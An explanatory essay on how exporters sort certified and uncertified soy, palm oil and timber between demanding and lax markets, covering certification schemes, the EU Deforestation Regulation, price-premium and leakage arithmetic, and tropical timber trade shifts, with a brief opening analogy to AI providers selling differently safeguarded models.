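# Diversion of uncertified commodities to less demanding export markets, and whether AI safety could be sold the same way

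## How certification came to cover only part of each commodity market

Diversion means selling goods that fail one market's standard in another market that does not apply it. The problem is familiar in the timber, palm oil and soy trades, where some countries and companies require proof that goods were produced legally or without clearing forests, while others buy on price and quality alone. A country with strict rules can therefore import compliant goods without changing how loggers and farmers work overall. Something similar could happen in artificial intelligence if a provider sold a model with strong safeguards to customers who demand them and a model with weaker safeguards to everyone else.

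Suppose a Brazilian exporter has 60,000 tonnes of soy, half grown on old farmland and half on land that farmers cleared of forest in 2022. A Dutch feed manufacturer and a Chinese crushing plant each want 30,000 tonnes, but only the Dutch firm asks for proof that its soy caused no recent deforestation. Before the Dutch firm asked for proof, the exporter loaded both ships from one heap, and each buyer got an even mixture. Now the exporter keeps two heaps and sends the soy from the old farmland to the Netherlands and the rest to China. The share of the Dutch firm's soy that comes from newly cleared land drops from half to zero, but the farmers still plant the same fields.

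The shipment to China is diversion, and the rearrangement as a whole is sorting, because the exporter gives the demanding buyer the compliant part of the existing supply without any change in production. Diversion can also happen when production does change. If the Dutch firm wanted 40,000 tonnes and paid enough to persuade some farmers to leave the forest standing, the exporter would still ship whatever failed the test to China. Trade figures that show diversion therefore do not prove that the demand had no effect on production.

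Sorting differs from fraud because nobody in this example lies. Fraud would mean passing off the 2022 soy as old-field soy, and better inspection could catch it. Even perfect inspection would leave sorting unchanged, since the Dutch firm receives exactly what it ordered. Sorting also differs from leakage, which is harm that a rule pushes to places, producers or buyers outside its reach. Researchers usually express leakage as a share of the harm avoided within the rule's reach. If a rule prevents 100 hectares of clearing on farms that supply Europe, and farmers elsewhere clear 40 extra hectares in response, leakage is 40 percent and the net saving is 60 hectares of forest. With pure sorting, the rule prevents no clearing, so there is no such share to calculate.

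### Three voluntary schemes

Private organisations began certifying commodities before any government required proof of how they were produced. Environmental groups, timber companies, foresters and indigenous organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, the year after governments at the Rio Earth Summit failed to agree on a binding forest treaty. The conservation organisation WWF, the consumer goods company Unilever, the Swiss supermarket chain Migros, Malaysian palm growers and others initiated the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) in 2004. WWF and Unilever also helped to organise the Round Table on Responsible Soy (RTRS) in 2006, with the Brazilian soy company Grupo André Maggi.

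The three work in much the same way. Members from business and civil society agree on a standard, and an outside auditor visits any producer who wants a certificate. An FSC auditor checks whether logging in the forest is lawful, how the owner treats workers and indigenous peoples, and what happens to rare habitats. The RSPO certifies a palm oil mill together with the plantations that feed it, and RTRS certifies farms. Each has its own rules on cleared land. RTRS, for example, excludes soy grown on natural land that farmers converted after 3 June 2016.

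The producer chooses and pays the auditor, which critics have long regarded as a conflict of interest. Companies further along the supply chain need their own certificates to sell the product as certified. In palm oil, these certificates last five years if the company passes an audit every year, according to Preferred by Nature, a non-profit that carries out the audits.

Certification stopped where it did largely because only some buyers will pay for it. Audits and leaving land uncleared both cost producers money, which they can recover only from buyers who pay extra for certified goods or refuse anything else. Because each certificate covers one forest, mill or farm, a company can certify about as much as those buyers will take and run its other sites as before. The RSPO is stricter on paper, since it requires member growers to work towards certifying all their plantations, but the growers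 propose their own timetables. Certified goods remain a minority of the world's palm oil and a very small share of its soy. A good deal of uncertified soy would pass the same tests because it grew on old farmland, but the owners never saw a reason to pay an auditor. "Compliant supply" includes that soy too.

### The four chain-of-custody models

A plantation's certificate is of little use to a soap maker unless someone can connect the palm oil to that plantation. The records and handling rules that do this are called the chain of custody. The RSPO recognises four chain-of-custody models: identity preserved, segregated, mass balance, and book and claim. For the first three, its chain-of-custody standard requires controls from the mill to the certified end product.

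Suppose a trader buys 100 tonnes of palm oil: 25 from certified plantation A, 15 from certified plantation B, and 60 from uncertified growers. The table applies Preferred by Nature's (2024) definition of each model to this purchase.

| Model | What the trader does with the oil | What the demanding buyer gets | What is left for other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | Keeps A's oil, B's oil and the uncertified oil in three tanks | 25 tonnes known to come from A, or 15 known to come from B | 60 tonnes of uncertified oil |
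| Segregated | Pools A and B, and keeps the uncertified oil in a second tank | 40 tonnes, all of it from certified plantations | 60 tonnes of uncertified oil |
| Mass balance | Pours everything into one tank and keeps accounts | 40 tonnes of the blend, with a mass-balance claim | 60 tonnes of the blend, with no claim |
| Book and claim | Handles all of it as ordinary oil | 40 credits from the growers, to set against ordinary oil bought anywhere | All 100 tonnes, with no claim |

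Under mass balance, certified and uncertified oil can be mixed. If a well-stirred tank holds 40 tonnes of certified oil and 60 tonnes of uncertified oil, a buyer who orders 40 tonnes of certified oil receives about 16 tonnes of it and 24 tonnes of uncertified oil. The remaining 24 tonnes of certified oil go to a buyer who didn't ask for it and doesn't know it is there. CommonShare's *RSPO Supply Chain Certification* explains that the certified volume a trader sells must match the certified volume coming in. Book and claim removes the physical link between certified oil and the buyer who pays for certification. Growers who sell credits must still meet the production standard, the RSPO notes, but their oil goes to the same places as ordinary oil.

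There is a decent case for the looser models. A smallholder whose fruit goes to the mill in a mixed truckload cannot keep it apart from the neighbours' fruit, and separate tanks are expensive. The farmer can still earn money by selling credits. The RSPO reports that smallholders in one Indonesian regency used this incentive to protect and restore their river ecosystem. A buyer who wants to support good growers may well do more by buying smallholder credits than by buying segregated oil from a large estate that was certified long ago.

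The choice of model makes almost no difference to the uncertified 60 tonnes. Under all four, the trader may sell that volume to anyone at any price, as long as nobody attaches a claim to it. FSC is slightly stricter. If a manufacturer mixes uncertified wood with certified wood under an FSC label, the uncertified wood must meet a lower standard, "controlled wood", which excludes wood from illegal logging and the conversion of natural forest, among other sources. Wood that fails this standard can still go to buyers who don't want a label.

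### From labels to import law

Voluntary labels left importers free to buy without asking how a commodity was produced. The United States was the first country to restrict that freedom, when Congress amended the Lacey Act in 2008. The act, a 1900 law against trade in poached game, had previously had little to do with timber. Since the amendment, it has been an offence to import or trade wood cut in breach of the laws of the country where it was harvested. Importers must also declare the species, country of harvest, quantity and value. A certificate can help an importer show that it took due care, which affects the penalty, but it does not make illegal wood legal. In 2015 the retailer Lumber Liquidators pleaded guilty over flooring that Chinese factories had made from timber illegally logged in the Russian Far East, and paid more than $13 million.

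The EU adopted its Timber Regulation in 2010 and has applied it since March 2013. The regulation forbids firms from putting illegally harvested timber on the EU market. Whoever first sells the wood there must gather information about its origin, assess the risk that it is illegal and reduce that risk. Later traders need only record whom they bought from and sold to.

These laws adopted the producer country's own definition of acceptable logging. If a government allowed a company to clear a forest for plantations, the timber was legal and could be imported. Neither law covered the palm oil or soy later grown on the cleared land.

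### The EU Deforestation Regulation

The EU Deforestation Regulation (EUDR), adopted in May 2023, extends the EU's rules on wood to six farm commodities and requires goods to be deforestation-free as well as legal. It repeals the Timber Regulation, though the older law still governs some wood from trees felled before 29 June 2023. Under Article 3, cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood, and listed products made from them, may enter the EU market only if they are deforestation-free, comply with the producing country's laws and are covered by a due diligence statement (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1115 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2024).

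A commodity counts as "deforestation-free" under the EU law if the land it comes from has not been deforested since 31 December 2020. Deforestation means converting forest to agricultural use, even where local law permits it. Forest means more than half a hectare of land with trees above five metres and a canopy covering more than a tenth of the ground, so ploughing up grassland or open savanna does not count. Because the cutoff predates the law, farmers gain nothing by hurrying to clear land before the law applies. The early cutoff also meant that most of the world's existing farmland qualified when the EU adopted the law, so an exporter with enough older farmland can supply Europe without asking any farmer to change anything.

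To prove where a product came from, the importer must file the coordinates, to six decimal places, of every plot that contributed to it. For plots above four hectares, the importer must trace the whole boundary, except for cattle, where one point for each establishment is enough. Officials can then compare the plots with satellite images. The importer may use certificates as supporting information in a risk assessment, but they cannot replace its own due diligence.

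In its answers to frequent questions, the European Commission (2026) rules out mass balance because it lets goods of unknown origin into the mixture. Segregation is enough, and identity preservation is unnecessary. If a bulk shipment contains soy from several hundred plots, one of which was deforested after 2020, and nobody can separate that plot's soy from the rest, the whole batch fails. An exporter who never fully empties a silo, and who draws out the oldest grain first, can safely declare the origin of all the grain that went in, going back over a quantity at least twice the silo's capacity. The Commission forbids declaring just enough plots to account for the tonnes sold to Europe, because that would be mass balance.

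Suppose that 40 of the trader's 100 tonnes are certified and also meet the EU's test, while the other 60 do not. If all the oil is stored in one tank, the trader could make a claim on 40 tonnes under mass balance, but under the EUDR none of it may enter the EU. If the trader keeps the two lots in separate tanks, the 40 tonnes may enter, and the EUDR does not prevent the trader from selling the other 60 outside Europe.

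Even a single farm can produce both goods that pass and goods that fail. The Commission describes a farm where soy grows on an old field and the owner has legally cleared another area since 2020. If cattle graze on the newly cleared area, they fail, but the soy can still pass as long as the importer declares only the old field. If soy grows on both areas, the importer must show that the risk of mixing is negligible. Only illegal clearing disqualifies the whole property, because the soy from the old field then fails the legality condition too.

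Because the EUDR regulates products, it was always likely to leave room for sorting. It places no direct duty on producers outside the EU unless they sell there themselves, and sorting can achieve its first stated aim, "minimising the Union's contribution to deforestation and forest degradation worldwide". The ban also covers exports from the EU, so a French forester may not sell non-compliant wood to China, although a Brazilian farmer may sell non-compliant soy there.

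Member states enforce the EU's deforestation regulation. Each year they must check at least 1 percent of the firms that deal in goods from low-risk countries, 3 percent for standard-risk countries and 9 percent for high-risk ones. According to the guide *EU Regulation on Deforestation-free Products (EUDR)*, they must also set the maximum fine for a company at no less than 4 percent of its annual EU turnover.

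None of these duties applies yet. The EU first set a starting date of 30 December 2024 for larger firms. It postponed that date by a year in December 2024, and by another year in December 2025, after the Commission found that its computer system would have to handle far more traffic than expected. Large and medium-sized firms must now comply from 30 December 2026, and Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test as palm oil giants risk violations* (2026) still gave that date on 30 October. Most micro and small firms have until 30 June 2027. Those already covered by the Timber Regulation must meet the December 2026 date, according to the European Commission's *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026).

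The second postponement also reduced the paperwork. Only the firm that first places a product on the EU market, or exports it, now files a due diligence statement. Micro and small farmers and foresters in low-risk countries who sell their own produce file a one-time simplified declaration, and may give a postal address instead of coordinates if it clearly identifies the land. In its May 2026 review, the Commission estimated that the simplifications together would cut companies' annual compliance costs by about 75 percent from the original level, and it proposed no further change to the basic law.

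In July the European Commission adopted a new product list, announced in its *EUDR* (2026) notice, and sent it to the Parliament and the Council for two months' scrutiny. The list drops leather and retreaded tyres and adds soluble coffee and certain palm oil derivatives from 30 December 2027. None of these revisions has changed the cut-off date or the ban on mixing.

Britain is preparing a less strict law. Defra's policy paper *The UK's approach to deforestation regulations* (2026) proposes that businesses with a turnover above £1 million check whether the same seven commodities comply with local law where they were produced. The ministry expects legislation in 2027 and intends to move to a deforestation-free standard "in due course". Northern Ireland, meanwhile, will follow the EUDR as part of its access to the EU's single market. If both plans go ahead, soy from land legally deforested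 in 2022 will meet the rules in Britain but not in Northern Ireland.

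## When selling to two kinds of buyer cancels the effect of demand

Exporters with enough compliant soy can meet a rule like the EUDR just by separating that soy from the rest, so the rule's effect on farming depends first on how much of the existing supply complies.

### Sorting a mostly compliant supply

Suppose a country exports 100 units of soy, 80 of them compliant, and the demanding buyers take 15. Before the rule, exporters mix all the soy, so the demanding buyers receive 12 compliant units and 3 non-compliant ones, while the other buyers receive 68 compliant and 17 non-compliant. After the rule, the demanding buyers receive 15 compliant units, and the other buyers receive 65 compliant and 20 non-compliant. The table compares this with a case in which the demanding buyers take 90 units.

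| Case | Demanding buyers get | Other buyers get | Total exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand of 15, before the rule | 12 compliant, 3 non-compliant | 68 compliant, 17 non-compliant | 80 compliant, 20 non-compliant |
| Demand of 15, after the rule | 15 compliant | 65 compliant, 20 non-compliant | 80 compliant, 20 non-compliant |
| Demand of 90, before the rule | 72 compliant, 18 non-compliant | 8 compliant, 2 non-compliant | 80 compliant, 20 non-compliant |
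| Demand of 90, after the rule | 90 compliant | 10 non-compliant | 90 compliant, 10 non-compliant |

When demand for compliant soy is 15 units, the non-compliant share of the soy left for other buyers rises from 20 percent to about 23.5 percent. Demand could grow more than fivefold, to 80 units, before any farmer had to do anything differently.

When demand for compliant soy reaches 90 units, sorting is no longer enough because only 80 compliant units exist. Producers must supply at least 10 more, and if total exports stay at 100, non-compliant output falls by half. Land cleared after the EUDR's cutoff date can't qualify, so the extra soy has to come from older farmland, such as former pasture or existing fields with higher yields. Forests benefit because some future clearing is no longer profitable.

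In practice the threshold is below 80, because exporters can only sell compliant soy that they can document and keep separate from other soy. If half of the 80 units come from farms with unmapped boundaries, an order for 50 units is enough to force exporters to respond. But their cheapest response is to map more farms, which doesn't protect any forest.

### Where a price premium comes from

Demanding buyers may not have to pay extra, even if they are willing to. Suppose they want 15 units and the owner of some compliant soy asks for $5 a unit above the ordinary price. The owners of the other 65 compliant units are selling at the ordinary price, so any of them would accept a premium of $4, and another would accept $3. Competition removes the premium, which leaves farmers no reward for changing their methods.

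Sedjo and Swallow (1999), in *Eco-Labeling and the Price Premium*, reached this result for wood. Some forests would already pass an audit. Their owners may give up some timber profit for the look of their woods, or companies may have to log under strict rules, as on public land in Canada. If those forests supply more than concerned consumers want, certified and uncertified wood sell at the same price. Surveys in which most shoppers say they would pay more for green products are therefore a poor guide to what producers will earn.

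The result changes if certification costs every producer something. A forest owner who pays $3 a unit for audits, and receives no more than an uncertified neighbour, will drop the certificate. Others will do the same until certified wood is scarce enough to sell for $3 more. A small premium can therefore exist without any change in production, because it covers audits and separate handling. Producers have a reason to farm or log differently only if the premium exceeds those costs.

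Such a premium appears when demand exceeds compliant supply. Suppose that, ignoring audit costs, replacing the 20 non-compliant units with compliant ones would cost $2 for the cheapest, $4 for the next, and so on up to $40. If the demanding buyers want 90 units, ten must be replaced, and the tenth costs $20. The premium has to reach about $20, or the tenth producer won't convert. The cost of the last conversion needed sets the premium, up to the most the buyers will pay. If they won't pay more than $12, only six producers convert, and the buyers get 86 units instead of 90.

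The premium is also an expensive way to persuade ten producers. Buyers pay it on every compliant unit, so they spend $1,800 in total to bring about changes that cost $110, and $1,600 of that goes to producers who were already compliant. The possibility of such windfalls was part of the early commercial case for certification. In *Is There a Commercial Case for Tropical Timber Certification?*, Varangis, Crossley and Braga (1995) expected little near-term commercial benefit for developing countries as a whole, but thought that individual firms with a niche strategy could do very well.

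Even a large premium doesn't settle what happens to the price of uncertified goods, which determines whether clearing is profitable for producers who don't convert. Sedjo and Swallow found that this price can rise or fall. If many producers switch to certified wood, uncertified wood becomes scarce and its price rises above its old level, so the producers who never changed also gain. If few switch, there is too much uncertified wood for the remaining buyers and its price drops. Swallow and Sedjo (2000), in *Eco-Labeling Consequences in General Equilibrium*, also showed that certification, by raising costs, could shift land towards uses with less ecological value, for example if owners find forestry less profitable and turn to something else.

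### When buyers leave the commodity

Some buyers respond to deforestation by giving up the commodity. A biscuit maker, for instance, might replace palm oil with sunflower oil. Unlike sorting, avoidance reduces total demand for the commodity, so the world price falls and producers grow less. Other buyers then buy more at the lower price, which offsets part of the effect.

Three numbers determine how much of the cut survives. The supply elasticity, *e*, is the percentage by which output falls when the price falls by 1 percent. The demand elasticity of the other buyers, *d*, is the percentage by which their purchases rise in response to the same fall. Their share of world consumption is *s*. Suppose the world consumes *Q* units, the demanding buyers cut their purchases by *X* units, and the price falls by a fraction *p*. Then:

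- producers cut output by *e·p·Q*;
- other buyers, who start with *s·Q* units, buy *d·p·s·Q* more.

The market clears when these two changes together absorb the whole cut:

*X = e·p·Q + d·p·s·Q*

Solving for the price gives *p = X / [Q(e + d·s)]*. Putting that back into *e·p·Q* shows that output falls by *X·e/(e + d·s)*. The share of the cut that survives as lower production is therefore

***e/(e + d·s)***

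In an example with *e* = 0.5, *d* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.9, the demanding buyers consume 10 units out of 100. If they stop buying, the price falls by about 13 percent. Producers then grow 6.5 fewer units and other buyers take 3.5 more, so production falls by 65 percent of the cut in demand.

The share of the cut that survives depends heavily on the elasticities. Owners of oil palms already bearing fruit will keep harvesting at almost any price that covers the cost of picking, so in the short run *e* might be only 0.1, and the surviving share drops to 27 percent. Over decades, as growers decide whether to replant, *e* is larger and more of the cut survives. If other buyers would not buy more at a lower price, *d* is zero and the whole cut survives.

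Boycotts of a single country do much worse. If European buyers shun Brazilian soy but buy American soy instead, Chinese buyers can make the opposite switch. Their demand for soy in general may respond little to price, but their demand for Brazilian soy in particular is very sensitive to it. With *d* at 5, the formula gives 10 percent. This kind of boycott is close to sorting by country instead of by farm.

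The formula assumes a single competitive world market in which a price change reaches every producer and buyer. It treats the demanding buyers' cut in purchases as fixed, so they don't come back when the price drops, and the cut must be small enough for the elasticities to hold steady. It also ignores the land needed for what those buyers consume instead, such as sunflowers. The formula measures output, but a fall in output helps forests only if harm falls too, and farmers might respond to a lower price by using less fertiliser on the same fields. *Leakage and boosting effects in environmental governance* (Bastos Lima, Persson and Meyfroidt, 2019) describes the same dependence in words for policies that restrict land use, explaining that leakage varies with the size of the price change, how far it spreads, and how much of it is absorbed by changes in demand and more intensive farming.

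Under these assumptions, a buyer who abandons a mostly compliant commodity can do more for forests than one who insists on compliant goods, because sorting doesn't reduce non-compliant output. If buyers avoid 10 units and total output falls by 6.5, with all producers shrinking in proportion, 1.3 of the lost units are non-compliant. The number is higher if farmers on newly cleared land have the thinnest margins and give up first. But avoidance also reduces the income of farmers who cleared nothing, who bear four-fifths of the fall in output in the proportional case.

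### When a label raises harmful output

The same arithmetic applies in reverse when a label attracts buyers. In *Eco-Labeling*, an article in the economics journal *Kyklos*, Mattoo and Singh (1994) divided consumers into those who are concerned about the environment and those who are not. They argued that a label may increase concern and raise demand for the environmentally friendly product, and that in some plausible cases sales of the harmful product then rise too.

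This can happen when producers cannot easily change their methods, which is how Sedjo and Swallow describe the assumption behind Mattoo and Singh's model, and when compliant supply exceeds what concerned consumers want even after the label has increased their demand. Both kinds of product then sell at the same price. The added demand raises that price, which gives every producer a reason to expand, whether or not the product carries a label.

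Suppose the concerned buyers in the first example trust the new label and buy 20 units instead of 15. With the elasticities used above and the other buyers at 85 percent of consumption, the price rises by almost 7 percent and output rises by about 3.3 units. If all producers respond alike, about 0.7 of those extra units are non-compliant and would not have been produced without the label.

Mattoo and Singh proposed an empirical test of whether a label would help in a given market. The danger is probably modest in commodities, because it arises only if the label raises total consumption rather than just redirecting it. A guarantee about the soy in chicken feed seems unlikely to make people eat much more chicken. The perverse result also depends on plentiful compliant supply. Once concerned buyers want more than 80 units, a premium appears, and some producers will move out of harmful production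 if they can change their methods.

Labels can backfire in a second way, even if every consumer is concerned about the environment. Bougherara, Grolleau and Thiébaut (2003), in *Can Labelling Policies Do More Harm Than Good?*, imagined a market where consumers buy 100 units of a product, each causing 0.5 units of damage, and every producer then switches to a greener version that causes 0.4. Total damage falls from 50 to 40 if consumption stays the same, but rises to 52 if shoppers no longer feel guilty and buy 130 units.

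### When one standard is cheaper than two

We have assumed so far that exporters can separate the two streams for free. In reality they need extra silos, tests and records, and if those cost enough, an exporter will bring everything up to the stricter standard.

Suppose one company owns all 100 units from the first example. Keeping the streams apart costs it $100 for a second store, plus $3 for every unit it sells as compliant. Converting all 20 non-compliant units instead, at the costs of $2 to $40 given earlier, would cost $420. If the demanding buyers want 15 units, separation costs $145, so the company will split its sales. If they want 90, the company must convert ten units anyway, for $110, and separation costs another $370. That comes to $480, so the company saves $60 by converting everything and running one stream. In this example, the company switches to one stream when the demanding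 buyers want 88 units. In general, a company will use one standard when converting the leftover units costs less than keeping the streams apart.

Crops can be hard to separate. In *Exporting Standards*, the law professor Anu Bradford (2014) describes the problem for American farmers who grow genetically modified crops, some of which the EU has not approved. To sell both in the EU and elsewhere, they must separate growing areas and stop pollen from drifting between fields. They and their distributors also need separate equipment, storage and shipping containers, and a way to trace the crop from farm to consumer. Some farmers have decided that this is too much trouble and grow only EU-approved varieties, wherever they intend to sell them.

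But the calculation for a single company overstates the cost of splitting a whole industry. Bastos Lima and Schilling-Vacaflor (2024), in *Supply chain divergence challenges a 'Brussels effect'*, point out that different producers can serve different buyers. They call splitting exports to suit buyers' requirements "supply chain divergence". If farms in an old agricultural district sell through one port to Europe, and farms on the forest frontier sell through another port to Asia, nobody needs two sets of silos. The industry can follow two standards even though each farmer follows only one. Splitting is expensive for companies mainly where compliant and non-compliant farms share trucks, mills and stores.

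### Bradford's conditions for a Brussels Effect

*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) describes the opposite of a split market. Its title refers to the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, either because firms find one standard cheaper than two or because other states copy the rules. Bradford calls the first version "de facto" and the second "de jure". The first can lead to the second, because exporters that have already paid to meet EU rules may lobby their own governments to impose the same rules on domestic competitors.

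Bradford gives five conditions. The jurisdiction needs a large market, institutions able to make and enforce rules, and a political preference for strict rules. It must regulate something that cannot move away, such as European shoppers, unlike financial trades, which investors can make elsewhere to escape a tax. Finally, it must be impossible or uneconomic for firms to divide their production or conduct between markets.

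The EUDR does reasonably well on three of the five conditions. The EU can exclude goods and fine importers, the rule is strict, and European consumers are not going to leave. Market size and divisibility are more doubtful.

However large the EU market is, an exporter depends on it less when it can easily sell its goods in other countries or sell more at home. Bradford gives the example of an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars. It had little effect on American manufacturers, who sold virtually no cars in Europe, but it did affect Japanese and Korean manufacturers, who sold many. For farm goods, Bastos Lima and Schilling-Vacaflor note that Europe is losing market share to countries such as China and India, while producer countries have found new uses for their own crops, including biofuel. An exporter with those alternatives can apply the European rule only to the goods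 it sells to Europe.

Firms may be unable to divide their business for economic, legal or technical reasons. Dow Chemical brought all its production into line with the EU's chemicals regulation, and Bradford says many American manufacturers do the same because making different products for different markets is expensive. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, American approval no longer mattered because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Google changed its data practices worldwide because it could not easily isolate the data it collected in Europe. Film distributors, by contrast, divide their market with region codes on DVDs, and a multinational company can easily pay different wages in different countries.

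Soy and palm oil fall in between. One shipload can meet a standard that the next one fails, much as with DVDs, but farms and mills upstream may share equipment in ways that make separation costly. Divisibility can also change. Bradford observes that firms that cannot separate their markets have a reason to develop technology to do so. The EUDR may speed this up for commodities, because an exporter who has recorded the coordinates of every plot in order to sell to Europe also knows which soy to send elsewhere.

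### Why production may change anyway

The sorting example leaves out several reasons for a company to go beyond what its demanding customers require. Some compliance costs are fixed, so a trader that has built a satellite system to monitor the farms supplying its European customers can add another thousand farms fairly cheaply. A farmer who has learned to get more from old fields may see no reason to stop. But fixed costs can also encourage a company to keep splitting its sales, since splitting costs less once the company has paid for a second storage site and a second set of records.

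Reputation may matter too. Bradford mentions the value of a uniform global brand, and in *Environmental Quality Provision and Eco-labelling* (2005), Valentini writes that firms hope a green reputation will help them avoid new taxes or closer inspection and borrow more easily from banks that worry about environmental risk. A bank that refuses to finance deforestation affects a company's sales to China as much as its sales to Europe. Reputation probably matters less to a commodity trader whose name never appears on a package.

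Good practice can also spread without any premium. Bastos Lima and colleagues call this a "boosting effect", the reverse of leakage. They cite research finding that when the Brazilian government blacklisted municipalities for high deforestation, deforestation fell in neighbouring municipalities too. They also cite a study of organic dairy farming, which spread between farms as neighbours made it easier to learn about the costs. But the Brazilian government could punish offenders, so the blacklist research offers only limited support for the idea that foreign buyers could have the same influence.

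Expectations about future rules could matter most, because clearing land is a long-term investment. Suppose a farmer thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the remaining buyers will adopt the EU's test, and that soy from newly cleared land would then sell for $12 a unit less. The expected loss is $4 a unit, which is enough to deter clearing that would otherwise have made a profit of slightly less than $4 a unit. This could deter even a farmer who sells nothing to Europe. Each postponement of the EUDR has presumably made such a farmer less worried.

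The same foresight can lead farmers to clear land sooner. A farmer who expects China to adopt a similar rule with a later cutoff date than the EU's has a reason to clear now.

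## Tropical timber: falling Western imports and rising Asian ones

Diversion should be easiest to find in timber, because American law has covered illegally logged imports since 2008 and EU law since 2013, and China and India had no comparable rules in those years. Tropical timber exports did shift from Western markets to Asian ones, but much of the shift came before the laws, and researchers have struggled to separate the laws' effect from the effects of a financial crisis and rising Asian demand.

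### Trade from 2001 to 2013

Masiero, Pettenella and Cerutti (2015), in *Legality Constraints*, used about 195,000 records from the UN's trade database to compare three importers that adopted legality laws during the period (the EU, the United States and Australia) with three that did not (China, India and Vietnam). The records cover four groups of tropical products: logs, sawnwood, plywood and veneers (thin sheets of wood).

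World trade in the four products fell 13 percent in volume, from 24.0 to 20.8 million cubic metres, while its value rose almost 5 percent. Imports by the three Western buyers halved. The table gives volumes in thousands of cubic metres. Its last two columns cover "agreement countries", exporters such as Cameroon and Indonesia that had entered voluntary partnership agreements with the EU. Under these agreements, the exporting country sets up a system to check that its timber is legal, and the EU accepts the resulting licences as proof.

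| Importer | All tropical timber, 2001 | All tropical timber, 2013 | From agreement countries, 2001 | From agreement countries, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 5,274 | 2,691 | 2,412 | 935 |
| United States | 1,459 | 641 | 597 | 275 |
| Australia | 75 | 36 | 17 | 12 |
| China | 3,497 | 2,457 | 1,136 | 875 |
| India | 490 | 2,015 | 45 | 185 |

The table omits Vietnam because its recorded import volumes are not credible. For 2001, the data show imports of 7 cubic metres from the agreement countries, at a cost of almost $6 million.

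India accounted for the growth in Asian volume. Its imports quadrupled while China's fell by 30 percent, although China paid more for the smaller amount. Together the two countries bought about 0.5 million cubic metres more in 2013 than in 2001, while Western buyers bought 3.4 million less. Most of the wood the West stopped buying therefore did not appear in Chinese or Indian import figures. Some of it was probably used in the producing countries, since Brazil and Indonesia had become major consumers of their own timber.

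The agreement countries show the same pattern. Western purchases from these countries fell by 60 percent and Asian purchases by 10 percent. This reduced the Western share of the six importers' purchases from 72 to 54 percent, even though Asia was also buying less.

Logs fit the idea of diversion best. The three Western buyers took 41 percent of the six importers' tropical logs in 2001 and 6 percent in 2013. By then, China and India accounted for about 66 percent of log imports worldwide. In sawnwood, the Asian share rose only from 19 to 24 percent. Both groups cut their plywood imports by about half. Western veneer imports rose 22 percent while Asian ones fell 39 percent, the opposite of what diversion would produce. The legality laws covered all four products, so they can't explain these differences by themselves.

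### Why the shift does not prove diversion

Masiero and colleagues conclude that diversion is quite clear for logs, less clear for sawnwood and not visible for veneer and plywood. They use "diversion" to mean a change of destination, whatever the legal status of the wood. They do not claim that the laws caused it.

The dates alone would make such a claim hard to support. The EU Timber Regulation applied during only the last ten months of the data, though traders knew years earlier that it was coming. The American law dates from the same year as the financial crisis, which hit construction in Europe and the United States much harder than in Asia. Western imports had begun to fall before the crisis.

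Other changes also reduced Western imports or raised Asian ones. Imports rose from 2 percent of Indian timber consumption in 1994 to more than 30 percent as incomes grew and domestic forests could not meet demand. Gabon banned log exports in 2010, and other producer countries required companies to process more wood before exporting it. European manufacturers replaced tropical veneer with plastics and laminates. Some of the low-grade logs that West and Central Africa sold to Asia could hardly have been sold elsewhere, even without the law.

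Prices also fit poorly with the idea that large amounts of rejected wood went to China, which should have lowered Chinese prices relative to European ones. The average price China paid for imports from the agreement countries, calculated as value divided by volume, rose from $234 per cubic metre in 2001 to $430 in 2013. The European average rose more slowly, from $336 to $464. These averages are only a rough guide because they mix raw logs with finished panels, and log export bans made logs scarcer.

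The biggest gap in the evidence is that customs codes record species and product but not legality, so trade volumes can't show whether exporters send legal wood to some markets and illegal wood to others. Masiero and colleagues collected estimates of the illegal share of timber imports, which were 16 to 19 percent for the EU, 20 to 26 percent for China, 17 percent for India and 10 percent for the United States. But these come from different studies, and the EU estimate dates from 2008, so they can't show whether the shares moved apart after the laws took effect.

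The laws could plausibly have contributed. A small exporter that can't afford a tracing system may give up on Europe and sell to Asia, or sell to a bigger exporter that has one. Importers also narrow the range of wood they buy. One Italian company with high-risk suppliers cut the number of species it imported from 120 to 25 in a year, and blamed the cost of the checks. The wood that such companies drop may be legal and lack only the paperwork.

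The agreements may even have led to better checks on the timber that went to Asia. Masiero and colleagues suggest that exporting countries tightened their controls while preparing to issue licences, and then sold a growing share of their timber to Asian buyers who had not asked for the extra checks.

### What Chinese buyers asked for in Gabon

Interviews can show what the new buyers wanted, which trade data can't. In *What Happens When the Market Shifts to China?* (2010), Kaplinsky, Terheggen and Tijaja studied timber from Gabon, a former French colony with forest on nearly 85 percent of its land. *World Development* published a later version, *China as a Final Market*, in 2011. Terheggen did the Gabonese fieldwork between November 2008 and March 2009, and scored from 1 to 5 how important each requirement was to European and Chinese buyers.

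European and Chinese buyers both cared about price. European buyers also wanted particular species, precise cuts and evidence of good practice, usually an FSC certificate or one from OLB, a scheme that verifies a company's right to log and sell the wood. Chinese buyers wanted large volumes, accepted medium quality and required neither certificate. The only formal requirement that mattered to both was a plant-health certificate. Sawmills used 2.5 cubic metres of logs for each cubic metre of sawnwood they sold to Europe, but only 2.05 for China, where buyers accepted pieces that Europeans would have rejected.

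China also wanted its wood unprocessed, because it had cheap labour and its own mills. Gabon's 2001 forestry law aimed to have companies process 75 percent of their wood before export by 2012. By 2006, Gabon was exporting more processed wood than logs to France, measured by the logs needed to make it, but China bought almost nothing but logs. In 2007, Gabon still exported 87 percent of its timber unprocessed.

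To estimate what Gabon was giving up, Kaplinsky and colleagues imagined it turning its whole annual harvest of 3.4 million cubic metres into a single product. Exporting it all as logs would employ about 6,300 people, compared with 17,000 for sawnwood, 19,400 for veneer and 35,000 for plywood. Veneer would earn about a quarter more foreign exchange than logs, and plywood 12 percent more. But Gabonese sawmills and veneer plants were so inefficient that they lost money and survived on their owners' profits from logs. Plywood made a much smaller profit than logs and needed about 19 times as much capital. The researchers therefore accept that going back to raw logs may have made economic sense at the prices of the time.

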